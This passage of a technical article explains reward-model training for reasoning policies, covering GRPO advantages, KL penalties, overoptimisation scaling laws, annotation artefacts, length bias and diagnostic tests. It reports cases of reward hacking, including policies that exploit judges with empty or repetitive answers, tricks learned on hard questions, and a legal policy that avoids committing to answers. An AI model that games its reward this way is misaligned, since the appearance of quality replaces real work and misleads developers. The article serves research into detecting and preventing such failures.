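| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

With summed credit, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy had fallen to about 30%, well below the untrained model. The runs that used the minimum instead stayed stable for more than 200 steps and reached the same accuracy as the rule-only run on one benchmark in about 30% as many steps. Both methods used the same PRM and training problems, so this is strong evidence that summing caused the early collapse.

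The mixture's 53.3% average is weaker evidence than it appears. Most of its lead on Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes from AMC23, a set of 40 problems, where it scored 82.5% and the other two runs scored 60.0%. On the other four benchmarks, the mixture averaged 46.0% and the other runs 45.4% and 45.3%. On the general Qwen2.5-7B, the mixture still leads by about 2.5 points without AMC23.

Using the minimum did not end reward hacking either. At step 270 of the PRM-only run, the PRM's reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Every PRM-only experiment eventually failed in the same way, with the policy giving empty or irrelevant replies. The accuracies in the table come from the best saved version of each model. Choosing that version required an answer key, so a developer with only the PRM would not have known when to stop training.

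Cheng and colleagues traced another failure to the baseline, the average that the algorithm subtracts to judge whether an answer is better than the others. They first subtracted the other answers' average score per step, once for every step. Suppose that average is 0.1 and two answers each total 0.4. The answer with two steps keeps 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, while the one with six steps ends up at 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. The policy therefore learned to write each answer as one very long step. Spreading the baseline over tokens instead of steps removed the bias toward fewer steps.

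A run with the mixed reward and doubled PRM scores broke down for a different reason. Around step 361, the policy began to produce long, highly repetitive answers that still ended in the right result, so the rule marked them correct. The PRM had no such repetition in its training data and did not detect it either, and accuracy collapsed within five updates.

### Comparing answers within a group

GRPO compares answers to the same question by turning each reward r into an advantage,

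A = (r − μ) / s

where μ is the mean reward of the group and s its standard deviation. The size of A sets how strongly the update reinforces or discourages the answer.

Suppose a judge gives each of eight answers a 1 or a 0 and accepts a share q of them. The mean is then q, and the sample standard deviation is √(8q(1 − q)/7). An accepted answer lies 1 − q above the mean, so its advantage is

A = √(7(1 − q) / (8q))

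| Accepted, out of eight | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 6 | 0.54 | −1.62 |

If the judge accepts all eight or none, every reward equals the mean and the question has no effect on the update.

This formula gives a large weight to a rare correct answer on a hard question, which is appropriate because a policy that solves a problem once in eight attempts should learn from that attempt. But the formula uses the judge's verdict, which can be wrong. Suppose one of the eight answers is an empty phrase that the judge mistakenly accepts. If the policy cannot solve the question, the phrase is the only accepted answer and gets an advantage of 2.47. If the question is easy and five of the other answers are correct, the phrase and each correct answer get 0.54, so the correct answers receive most of the reinforcement.

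Lyu and colleagues measured this effect while training a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against judges that a policy can fool. Early in training, these judges accepted 19% to 23% of the answers to hard questions and 61% to 67% of the answers to easy ones. The corresponding advantages were 1.7 to 2.0 on hard questions and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones, and an accepted trick received an advantage about 2.6 times as large on a hard question as on an easy one. In 7 of 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the question pool, the policy learned to exploit the judge on the hard questions but not on the easy ones. The reverse never happened. The hard and easy pools came from partly different sources, so difficulty may not account for the whole difference. The experimenters had also planted the tricks through fine-tuning to make them common enough to study.

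When the reward is a continuous score, dividing by the standard deviation can also turn a tiny difference into a large advantage. Suppose a PRM gives seven answers 0.80 and one answer 0.81. The standard deviation is also tiny, so the advantage of the eighth answer is again 2.47. If all eight solutions are equally sound, training reinforces whatever earned the extra 0.01, perhaps a neater layout, as strongly as it would a lone correct answer on a hard problem.

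Length can also affect training through the update, independently of the reward model. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a common form of GRPO that averages each answer's contribution over its tokens. Each token in a rejected 2,000-token answer is therefore discouraged half as strongly as each token in a rejected 1,000-token answer. Some versions of GRPO, including the one Lyu and colleagues used, average over all the tokens in the batch instead.

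GRPO also clips the update. Once a token's probability has moved outside a set range, for example 0.8 to 1.3 times its earlier value, moving it further in the favoured direction no longer improves the training objective. Clipping slows the policy's change within one update but does not limit how far the policy can drift over hundreds of updates.

### The KL penalty

To limit the total drift, developers can subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy π₀. This is the average of log[π(y)/π₀(y)] over the answers y that the trained policy π writes. It is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as π favours answers that π₀ would rarely have written. The objective becomes

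average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where the coefficient β sets the price of drifting. As Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, note, the policy that maximises this has a closed form: its probability for each answer is proportional to π₀(y)·e^(r(y)/β).

In the train question from the beginning, a long, wrong solution scored 0.9, a short, right one scored 0.6, and the policy started out writing the long one 20% of the time. Without a KL penalty, training would push that share toward 100%. With β = 0.1 it settles at 83%, with β = 0.3 at 40%, and with β = 1 at 25%. The penalty depends on how much the policy has changed, regardless of whether the change was good, so if the scores were swapped, it would hold back the shift toward the right solution just as strongly.

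The KL penalty also does little to prevent small habits. If a policy that used to end 10% of its traces with "I have double-checked this" starts to do so every time, the divergence from that change is log 10, or about 2.3. At β = 0.001, the coefficient that Cheng and colleagues and Fan and colleagues used, the penalty is 0.0023. Even a slight increase in reward for the phrase would outweigh it.

GRPO originally included the penalty to prevent reward hacking, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), but recent training recipes such as those for GLM-4.5 and Olmo leave it out.

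### Overoptimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of what happens as a policy drifts. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used those labels to train smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a GPT-3-type policy against a proxy and tracked both models' scores.

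The proxy's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, peaked and then fell. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

- R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning
- R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, which samples n answers and keeps the one the proxy likes best

Here α and β are constants fitted to each proxy, and this β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient. For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, it peaks at 1.79 when d ≈ 4.5 (a KL of about 20) and returns to zero at d ≈ 12.2.

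Larger proxies and more training data gave higher peak gold scores. Proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier and did not raise the gold score attainable at a given KL, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their settings.

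Gao and colleagues observed the gold score fall after its peak, so the proxy's errors cannot all have been normally distributed noise unrelated to quality. With only such noise, selecting for a high proxy score would select partly for quality and partly for luck. If quality and noise had equal variance, half of any gain in the proxy score would be a gain in quality, so the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but would never fall. A surface feature that the proxy overrates would produce a fall, because the policy can keep adding it while the content gets worse.

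*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the reward model's accuracy in ranking its highest-scoring answers determines the outcome. If that ranking is wrong, results can look fine at a small KL divergence and collapse at a larger one.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Smaller models and models with a tighter KL limit relied more on simple features such as length. A tight KL limit may therefore favour surface features because they are the easiest to change.

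How far a policy can safely drift from its starting point depends on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad and colleagues find that the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the KL divergence allowed. The gain grows with K until K reaches about log M. Beyond that, the data cannot support any further gain, and the policy risks optimising the reward model's mistakes. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the range they tested, would raise the limit by only about 40% if the gain were strictly proportional to √log M. Their measurements fit the formula well, but a plain log M fits nearly as well for the smallest reward models. They also reweighted or selected from answers that a fixed model had already written, so the formula is untested on a policy that learns to write new ones.

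Liu, Yu and colleagues repeated the gold-model design with current models and GRPO. They used the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to imitate its scores on general instructions. Most policies trained against judges that scored without reasoning first reached the maximum training reward of 9, while their gold scores rose and then fell. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the fall, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it. With judges that reasoned first, gold scores kept rising, but inspection showed that the policy had found a kind of answer that the gold judge also overrated. Because a gold model can make such errors, an answer key is a better check where one exists.

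Such checks exist for reasoning, and they show the same divergence, but they have not yet provided a comparable formula. In both the step-270 failure in PURE and the medical run with mean scores, reward rose while accuracy fell on questions with known answers. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning policy that learned to avoid committing to an answer. Between steps 15 and 45 of a planned 476, its reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%.

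The KL in that run was 0.00725 at step 45, thousands of times smaller than the values at which the 2022 policies peaked. The units may differ, though, because training logs often give KL per token. At that rate, a 500-token answer would have a total KL of 3.6. Even so, accuracy was already falling at the second measurement, so a KL limit based on the 2022 curves would have taken effect too late.

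## How training data teaches surface features

A KL penalty slows a policy's drift toward answers that the reward model overrates, but it does not correct the overrating, much of which comes from the training data. The losses described earlier favour any feature that predicts the label, so the reward model can learn to score a phrase or layout highly just because it appears more often in good examples than in bad ones. That difference may come from whoever labelled the examples or from how developers produced them.

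### Annotation artefacts

A clear early case comes from natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true (entailment), possibly true (neutral) or definitely false (contradiction). For two standard datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each type. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone. The correct label depends on the premise, so the classifier should have done no better than always guessing the most common label. On SNLI it scored 67.0%, against 34.3% for guessing. On MultiNLI's two test sets it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, against about 35% for guessing.

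The classifier used only single words and adjacent word pairs, so it predicted the labels from wording alone. Workers often wrote a contradiction by adding a word like "not" or "nobody", an entailment by replacing a specific word with a general one such as "animal", and a neutral sentence by adding a purpose. Gururangan and colleagues call these patterns annotation artefacts. Some may come from the workers' instructions, which gave "animals outdoors" as an entailment for two dogs running through a field, and puppies running "to catch a stick" as the neutral example. Neutral hypotheses also tended to be longer, with a median of nine tokens, while 60% of entailed ones had seven or fewer.

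To find the telling words, they used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log [p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label))]

In the invented set of 1,000 reasoning steps above, "let me double-check" appeared in 450 of the 500 valid steps and 100 of the 500 invalid ones. Its PMI with "valid" is log [0.45 / (0.55 × 0.5)], or 0.49, and with "invalid" it is −1.01. An unrelated phrase would score zero with both. A developer can run this calculation on every phrase in a dataset before training. In the inference datasets, though, even the words most strongly associated with a label were fairly rare, and the artefacts were varied, so deleting a few words would not have solved the problem.

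Models given both sentences also seemed to rely on these cues. Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. Some of that gap may arise because the second group is harder for other reasons. The 72.7% score is still far above chance, so the model had learned some inference along with the cues.

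Other datasets had the same flaw. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites a study in which models given only the hypothesis did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten datasets. But *Adversarial NLI* (2019) found that such models did poorly on its adversarially collected examples. On two of its three rounds of data, however, a strong model given both the premise and the hypothesis did little better than one given the hypothesis alone, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of the test.

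For reasoning traces, the nearest equivalent is to hide the question and measure how well a classifier predicts the label from the trace alone. The comparison is looser, because a trace often restates the question and some arithmetic errors are visible without seeing the question. A stricter version gives the classifier only features that cannot show whether a trace is correct, such as token count and number of line breaks.

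### Labellers who prefer longer answers

People who compare two answers may prefer the longer one, sometimes with good reason, because it covers more. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much length contributes to RLHF. They trained reward models on three sets of comparisons and used each reward model to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. In WebGPT, people chose between answers to a question. In Stack, upvotes on technical forums determined which answer counted as preferred. In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies, with instructions that made one worse.

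All three policies learned to write longer answers. To see how much of the gain in reward came from length, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers into bands of 20 tokens and compared rewards before and after training within each band. They also ran the training again with a reward that depended on nothing but length:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

This peaks at a target length L, which they set to 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD.

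| Dataset | Mean tokens, before and after training | Share of reward gain within length bands | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100, 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203, 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59, 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain came from longer answers, since answers of a given length scored hardly any better than before. The length-only reward also reproduced nearly all the improvement in win rate over the untrained model.

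The simulated annotators that decided the win rates, built on OpenAI's models, may have favoured long answers, but this cannot fully explain the results. When Singhal and colleagues sampled eight RLCD answers from the untrained model and kept the longest, the chosen answers averaged 117 tokens but won only 52% of comparisons. The policy trained on length alone averaged 98 tokens and won 64%. When they removed the KL penalty, that policy averaged 163 tokens and won 51%. They suggest that the penalty ruled out repetitive text, so the policy had to lengthen its answers with descriptive detail.

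The datasets favored longer answers only slightly, but the correlation between reward and length was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. Length is easy for a network to detect, and when the network cannot assess the content, even a slight tendency toward longer answers in the data may be the best available clue to which answer was preferred. The reward models picked the preferred answer only 61.5% of the time on WebGPT, 70% on Stack and 80% on RLCD, so they could have relied on length in many comparisons.

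These 2023 results are for chat answers, but length is still a concern. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) describe the correlation between reward and length as a recurring problem. They studied how length is coupled with sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in the responses of eight language models. They also surveyed 30 published works on correcting learned preferences and found that none reported the evidence needed to show it had removed a bias rather than shifted the policy toward a related one.

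Labelling mistakes can do more damage when they come from a labeller's preference for a phrase than when they are random. In the invented set of 1,000 steps, judging by the phrase "let me double-check" gives the wrong label on 150. Suppose the phrase misleads the labeller on 100 of those 150, and the labeller gets everything else right. A network that verifies every step then agrees with 900 labels, while one that looks only for the phrase agrees with 950. Training therefore favours relying on the phrase, even if the network could verify the steps. If the 100 mistakes were random, verification would still agree with 900 labels, but the phrase would agree with only about 780.

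### Traces from different writers

A dataset can teach a surface feature even if every label is correct. To collect enough good and bad traces, a developer may sample from several models, and the stronger ones will supply more of the good traces. Suppose two models write equal numbers of traces, one is right 90% of the time and the other 40%, and only the stronger one habitually writes "therefore". If a network uses this word to identify the writer, then accepts everything from the stronger model and rejects everything from the weaker one, it agrees with 75% of the labels without checking any reasoning.

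In reinforcement learning, one policy writes all the traces, so knowing who wrote a trace no longer helps predict whether it is correct. But the policy can still get a higher reward by writing "therefore".

Taking the right and wrong traces for each question from the same model removes this cue, but not features that vary within one model's output. In *ShorterBetter*, for example, wrong traces were on average much longer than right ones for the same problem. A reward model trained on such pairs could learn to penalise length, even in traces that need to be long.

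### Errors made to order

When wrong or harmful traces are scarce, developers often have a language model write them, and the instruction to write a bad trace can affect its wording as well as its reasoning. One student project trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to recognise "unsafe" reasoning using synthetic examples, and the unsafe ones contained tell-tale phrases. A high score on test examples from the same source would be weak evidence that the model recognises unsafe reasoning, because those examples contain the phrases too.

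A keyword search is the right baseline for the BERT score. If the phrases appeared in 95% of unsafe traces and 1% of safe ones, searching for them would classify 97% of a balanced test set correctly, and a BERT score of 98% would be only one point better. Both could fail on real traces, where unsafe reasoning need not contain any of the phrases.

Inserting an error into a correct trace gives much closer comparisons. For the tests in *EST-PRM*, Shihab and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write solutions, then prompted it to corrupt half the dataset by putting a plausible calculation error, sign flip or logical inversion in the middle of a correct solution. Because a change in style would reveal which solutions were corrupted, they reviewed 200 of the corrupted solutions by hand. Of these, 98% kept the tone and formatting of the original, and in every valid case the inserted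 error caused the wrong answer. They excluded the invalid or ambiguous cases.

That rules out obvious giveaways, but a classifier can detect patterns that a reader would miss. Neutral hypotheses in SNLI are a couple of words longer on average, which someone reading one sentence at a time would hardly notice, but a classifier trained on thousands of examples can use the difference. Placing every error in the middle of a solution also creates a pattern. Shihab and colleagues used these solutions as a test set, where this matters less, but a PRM trained on them could learn to give middle steps lower scores.

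A stronger check is to train a simple classifier to tell corrupted traces from originals, with all numbers masked so that it cannot use the arithmetic. If it does much better than chance, the corruption has changed the wording detectably. It would help to have the model also rewrite the correct traces without adding errors, so that any changes in wording caused by rewriting appear in both groups.

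### Step labels from sampling

Step labels based on sampled continuations, as in Math-Shepherd, have a different problem in that they can pass false steps and fail sound ones. A step gets a hard label of 1 if at least one of eight continuations reaches the correct answer, so if each continuation succeeds with probability p, the step passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁸. A false step therefore passes 83% of the time if the completer recovers from it one time in five, while a sound step in a problem so hard that only one continuation in twenty succeeds passes 34% of the time.

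The sound steps that fail come mostly from hard problems, and the false steps that pass come mostly from easy ones. A PRM can therefore lower its loss by recognising what hard problems look like, perhaps from dense notation or advanced vocabulary, and giving their steps low scores, whereas random mistakes would mainly slow its learning. This could help explain why the PRM that Zhang, Zheng and colleagues trained on such labels rejected so many error-free Omni-MATH solutions, though that result alone does not show which features the PRM used.

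### How the Thinking Reward Model's data was built

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, set out to score the quality of a trace separately from the correctness of its answer. Their Thinking Reward Model (TRM) learned from pairs of traces that they produced as follows:

1. They sampled 64,000 science and mathematics questions with checkable answers.
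2. Seven open models from three families (Qwen3, DeepSeek-Distill and GPT-OSS) each wrote four traces per question, with a limit of 8,192 tokens.
3. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, checked the final answers, and only traces with correct answers stayed in the dataset.
4. They split each trace into steps, and DeepSeek-V3.2 linked each step to the earlier ones it built on. The resulting graph shows where the reasoning branches and where branches merge.
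5. DeepSeek-V3.2 compared two traces for the same question on efficiency and effectiveness, both for the overall structure and for the individual steps, and then gave an overall verdict. It repeated this three times in each order of presentation. Pairs with ties or inconsistent verdicts dropped out.
6. They took at most four pairs per question, which left 103,000 pairs for training and about 1,500 for validation.

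The way the pairs are built removes several cues. Both traces in a pair answer the same question, so the topic cannot predict the winner, and the cap of four keeps any one question from dominating. Reversing the order removes the judge's bias toward whichever trace comes first. Since both answers are right, the TRM cannot learn to prefer a trace just because its answer looks plausible. Zhang, Li and colleagues added the answer filter after finding that the judge had difficulty comparing a mostly sound trace that had an error at the end with one that reached the right answer by spurious steps.

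The filter does not remove all unsound reasoning. In one published example, a trace cancels terms wrongly, arrives at 1 = 2^(13/12), starts again and finishes with the correct answer. Pairs that include such traces can teach the TRM about validity as well as style.

Length is still a cue, partly by design. The judge is instructed to penalise filler, hedging, repeated paraphrases and needless rechecking. On their project page, Zhang, Li and colleagues also list avoiding "overlong global plans" among the criteria. Shorter traces should therefore win more often, and the shorter trace scored higher in both published examples of TRM scores. Singhal and colleagues found the opposite bias. Removing redundancy is a reasonable goal, but a network can also fit these labels by preferring short text, including text that is short because it skips a necessary check.

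The paper and its appendices report no control for trace length. They do not give the average lengths of winning and losing traces or compare traces of equal length. They also do not report how often the shorter trace wins, so readers cannot tell how much of the TRM's 88.6% agreement with the validation labels a token count alone would achieve. The dataset is public, so this would be easy to calculate.

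Two other results help to interpret the 88.6%. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which detects incorrect steps, agreed with only 46.3% of the labels, so the labels mostly reflect something other than step correctness as that model measures it. Three human experts who judged a sample of 400 pairs agreed with the labels 90.0% of the time, excluding ties, and three other language models agreed 86.3% to 93.0% of the time. This is good evidence that the labels are not just a quirk of DeepSeek-V3.2. The agreement doesn't show whether the labels reflect economy or just brevity, because raters who prefer concise reasoning would mostly choose the shorter trace too.

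Wording may be another leftover cue. In the paper's counts, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-Distill often begin a passage with "therefore", while GPT-OSS does so less and often uses "need", as in "Need to compute". These words would predict the winner if pairs mix model families and one family wins more often, but the paper does not report whether pairs mix families or how often each family wins. When the judge compares overall structure, it reads one-sentence summaries instead of the original text, which hides some of the wording. But it reads the original text when it compares individual steps and when it gives the overall verdict, and the TRM reads only the original.

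The TRM did improve accuracy, from 44.7% to 64.0%, when it chose among 16 answers from Qwen3-8B on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Some of this gain could come from a preference for short traces, which were also more accurate in experiments by Hassid and colleagues. The evaluation doesn't include a comparison with simply choosing the shortest of the 16.

For reinforcement learning, Zhang, Li and colleagues combined the TRM's score t with an answer check v, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

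r = v × (1 − α + α × σ(t))

With α = 0.2, a wrong answer gets a reward of 0 and a correct one gets between 0.8 and 1. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this reward raised average accuracy from 44.0% with the answer check alone to 46.0% on five mathematics benchmarks, and from 27.9% to 31.1% on five broader ones. At α = 0.8, the averages were 43.8% and 28.1%, so weighting the TRM more heavily removed nearly all of the gain.

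The TRM can have a large influence even when α is small. If all eight answers in a group are correct, their rewards differ only because of the TRM's score, and α cancels out when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The TRM's score alone then determines which traces GRPO reinforces, so any bias toward length or layout has full effect.

The published traces are too few to show whether this happened. In both comparisons between trained policies, the TRM-trained policy's trace has numbered step headings and a closing verification section, and the baseline trace has neither. One verification section substitutes the solution back into all three equations, while the other mostly asserts that the earlier work was correct. The TRM-trained policy's reasoning was still better in both cases, because the baseline traces contained mistakes.

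### Matched pairs and edited examples

A matched pair is a good and a bad example that are as alike as possible except in the property that decides the label. A developer can look for such pairs among existing traces, for instance a right and a wrong solution from the same model to the same question, within a few tokens of the same length. Close matches may be rare, however. The developer can also make pairs by inserting errors, as Shihab and colleagues did. This method produces plenty of pairs, but the developer has to check them for signs of editing, which natural pairs don't have.

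Counterfactual augmentation adds edited examples to the training data so that the label no longer correlates with the surface feature. For example, the short, correct solution to the train question ends in 155. Changing "Take off 25" to "Take off 35" and the answer to 145 makes the solution wrong but keeps the same style, so the original should be labeled as better. Adding "Let me double-check" without any check changes the style but not the reasoning, so the two versions should be labeled as a tie.

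The pairwise loss can express such a tie by counting half of each outcome. If d is the difference between the two scores, the loss is

L = −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d)

which is smallest at d = 0, where it equals 0.69. At d = 1 it is 0.81, so training pushes the two scores together.

Crome, a method published in 2025, uses both kinds of example. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, then rewrites answers to be better or worse on one of them. Other pairs differ mainly in irrelevant ways and count as ties. The method's success depends on that language model. If it lists a confident tone as a quality of a good explanation, the edited data will train the reward model to favor that tone.

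### Balancing, and what it costs

Balancing keeps the original examples but evens out how often a feature appears with each label. Gururangan and colleagues thought this more promising than deleting examples that a simple classifier gets right. If a developer deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains mostly in entailed and neutral examples and becomes a cue for those labels. The deleted examples may also be good ones. Inference includes knowing that a dog is an animal, even if "animal" appears too often under one label.

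Singhal and colleagues balanced their preference data so that the longer answer was preferred as often as the shorter one. They did this by grouping pairs by difference in length, in bins of ten, and making the distribution symmetric.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Correlation with length before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% | 52.6% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
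| Stack | 70% | 61.9% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 80% | 73.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

On WebGPT and Stack, balancing removed the correlation between length and reward but lowered accuracy by eight or nine points, leaving the WebGPT model barely more accurate than chance. On RLCD, it lowered accuracy by seven points and left most of the correlation in place, so features other than which response was longer must have kept reward correlated with length.

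The balanced models may be less accurate on the test because its pairs, like the training pairs, favor longer answers. If so, a model that relies less on length would score lower even if it judged quality just as well. But some of the loss may reflect worse judgment, because length can be legitimate evidence of quality.

Suppose that in 300 of 1,000 pairs of proofs, the shorter one loses because it omits a case. In the other 700, length is unrelated to quality and the longer proof wins half the time, so the longer proof wins 650 pairs overall. To balance the set, a developer keeps the 350 pairs that the shorter proof won and a random 350 of the 650 that the longer proof won. This discards about 140 of the 300 pairs with a missing case. A network that can spot a missing case still has about 160 examples to learn from. If a network can only use length, its accuracy on similar pairs falls from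 65% to 50%, because length no longer predicts the winner in its training data.

More preference labels would not settle how much weight a reward model should give to length. Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and all other measured features are known. By this definition, a proof's length is relevant if nobody has measured completeness, because length is then a proxy for it. Once completeness is measured, length may become spurious. Preference labels alone can be consistent with either case, so a developer needs other evidence to distinguish them, such as gold labels or edits that lengthen a proof without completing it.

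## Tests that reveal surface features before training

A developer can check a reward model for reliance on surface features before training a policy against it. The reward model's parameters stay fixed during these tests, so its score for a trace changes only if the text does. The least demanding tests reuse scores the developer already has. Others need new scores for traces with parts deleted or edited, and the most demanding examine activity inside the network.

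### Comparing the model with length alone

Suppose a developer collects 100 pairs of traces, each with a correct and an incorrect solution to the same question. The correct solution is longer in 70 of the pairs, so a rule that always picks the longer one would be right 70 times. If the reward model prefers the correct solution in 74 pairs, it is right only four more times than that rule.

| Pairs | Reward model correct | Longer-is-better rule correct |
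|---|---|---|
| Correct solution longer (70) | 68 (97%) | 70 (100%) |
| Correct solution shorter (30) | 6 (20%) | 0 (0%) |
| All (100) | 74 (74%) | 70 (70%) |

In the 30 pairs where length misleads, the model is right 20% of the time. The sample is small, but the 95% confidence interval, about 10% to 37%, is still entirely below the 50% expected from guessing. The model's four-point lead over the rule is much less certain. They choose the same solution in 92 pairs, and the model is right in six of the other eight. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 29% of the time.

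The split does not prove that length itself causes the errors. Questions with short correct solutions may be harder to judge, or the model may be responding to something that usually comes with length, such as a check at the end of the solution.

The baseline also depends on which traces the developer compares. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) graded 74,944 answers from eight open models. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, length alone separated right from wrong answers with an AUC between 0.838 and 0.929. Those figures come from pooling answers to different problems, and hard problems tend to produce both longer answers and more mistakes. A reward model with an AUC of 0.85 on a pooled test set may therefore have learned little beyond length. GRPO compares answers to the same question, so a developer training with it needs a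 baseline calculated within each question.

Features that seem unrelated to length can also be proxies for it. For one model, Althoubi counted hedging words such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps", and the count predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.807. What remained of the count after subtracting the part that length could predict had an AUC of 0.474, slightly worse than chance. A developer can do the same with reward scores by fitting a line that predicts score from length and testing what is left over.

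A linear fit can miss part of the effect of length. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted DeepSeek-R1's MATH-500 answers into tenths by length. Accuracy peaked at 93.3% in the third and fourth tenths and fell to 44.4% in the longest. A baseline that groups answers into length bands can capture this rise and fall, which a rule that always prefers longer or shorter answers would miss. In Althoubi's data, length predicted correctness less well on other benchmarks, with the AUC falling by between 0.079 and 0.220, so a baseline calculated on one test set does not carry over to another.

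### Lengthening a fixed answer

*U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty estimates, points out that comparing traces of similar length is still observational. Its alternative is to keep the question and answer fixed and lengthen only the reasoning, so any systematic change in the estimate comes from the added text.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tests whether verbosity affects the scores of five reward models. For each grade-school problem, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote an incorrect solution, averaging 184 words, and a correct one, averaging 171. It then rewrote the correct solution more verbosely, to an average of 477 words. If verbosity did not affect a reward model's scores, the correct solution would score above the incorrect one equally often in either version.

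| Reward model | Prefers concise correct solution | Prefers verbose correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The older DeBERTa model performed at chance until the correct solution became longer, so its 83.7% score reflects the solution's length rather than its mathematics. The four newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, prefer short ones. A developer who tested only for a preference for long answers would have missed this bias.

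Some of the drop could come from mistakes or clutter that the rewriting introduced. But most of Skywork-Qwen-8B's drop came from the verbosity itself. Its accuracy on the verbose solutions rose from 71.0% to 81.4% when Fein and colleagues removed from its activations the direction that distinguished verbose from concise solutions.

### Deleting part of the input

Gururangan and colleagues hid the premise from a classifier to find out how much the hypothesis alone gave away. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, applied a similar idea to finished reward models. They tested two PRMs from the company Skywork and two models from the RLHFlow project, one an outcome reward model and the other a PRM. They made six changes to the input:

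- deleting the question
- deleting the first half of the solution's steps
- deleting the second half
- deleting every step and leaving only the final answer
- swapping the question for a different one
- replacing the numbers in the question with random ones

The effect of each change was the absolute difference between the original and new scores, using 32 solutions per question. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model, deleting the question generally changed the scores least, while deleting all the steps changed them most. Changing the numbers in the question had a larger effect than deleting the question, especially on grade-school problems.

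Rankings followed a similar pattern. Xu and colleagues compared the order of the candidate solutions before and after each change, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the order stays the same. The correlation was highest when they deleted the question. They then used each reward model to choose the best of several candidates. The table shows the average accuracy of the chosen solutions on four mathematics benchmarks.

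| Reward model (candidates) | No selection | Full input | Question deleted | Second half deleted | Question swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork PRM, 1.5B (16) | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 64.6% | 65.4% |
| Skywork PRM, 7B (16) | 64.4% | 67.4% | 67.2% | 64.5% | 64.7% |
| RLHFlow outcome model, 8B (8) | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 32.6% | 24.0% |
| RLHFlow PRM, 8B (8) | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 29.7% | 23.2% |

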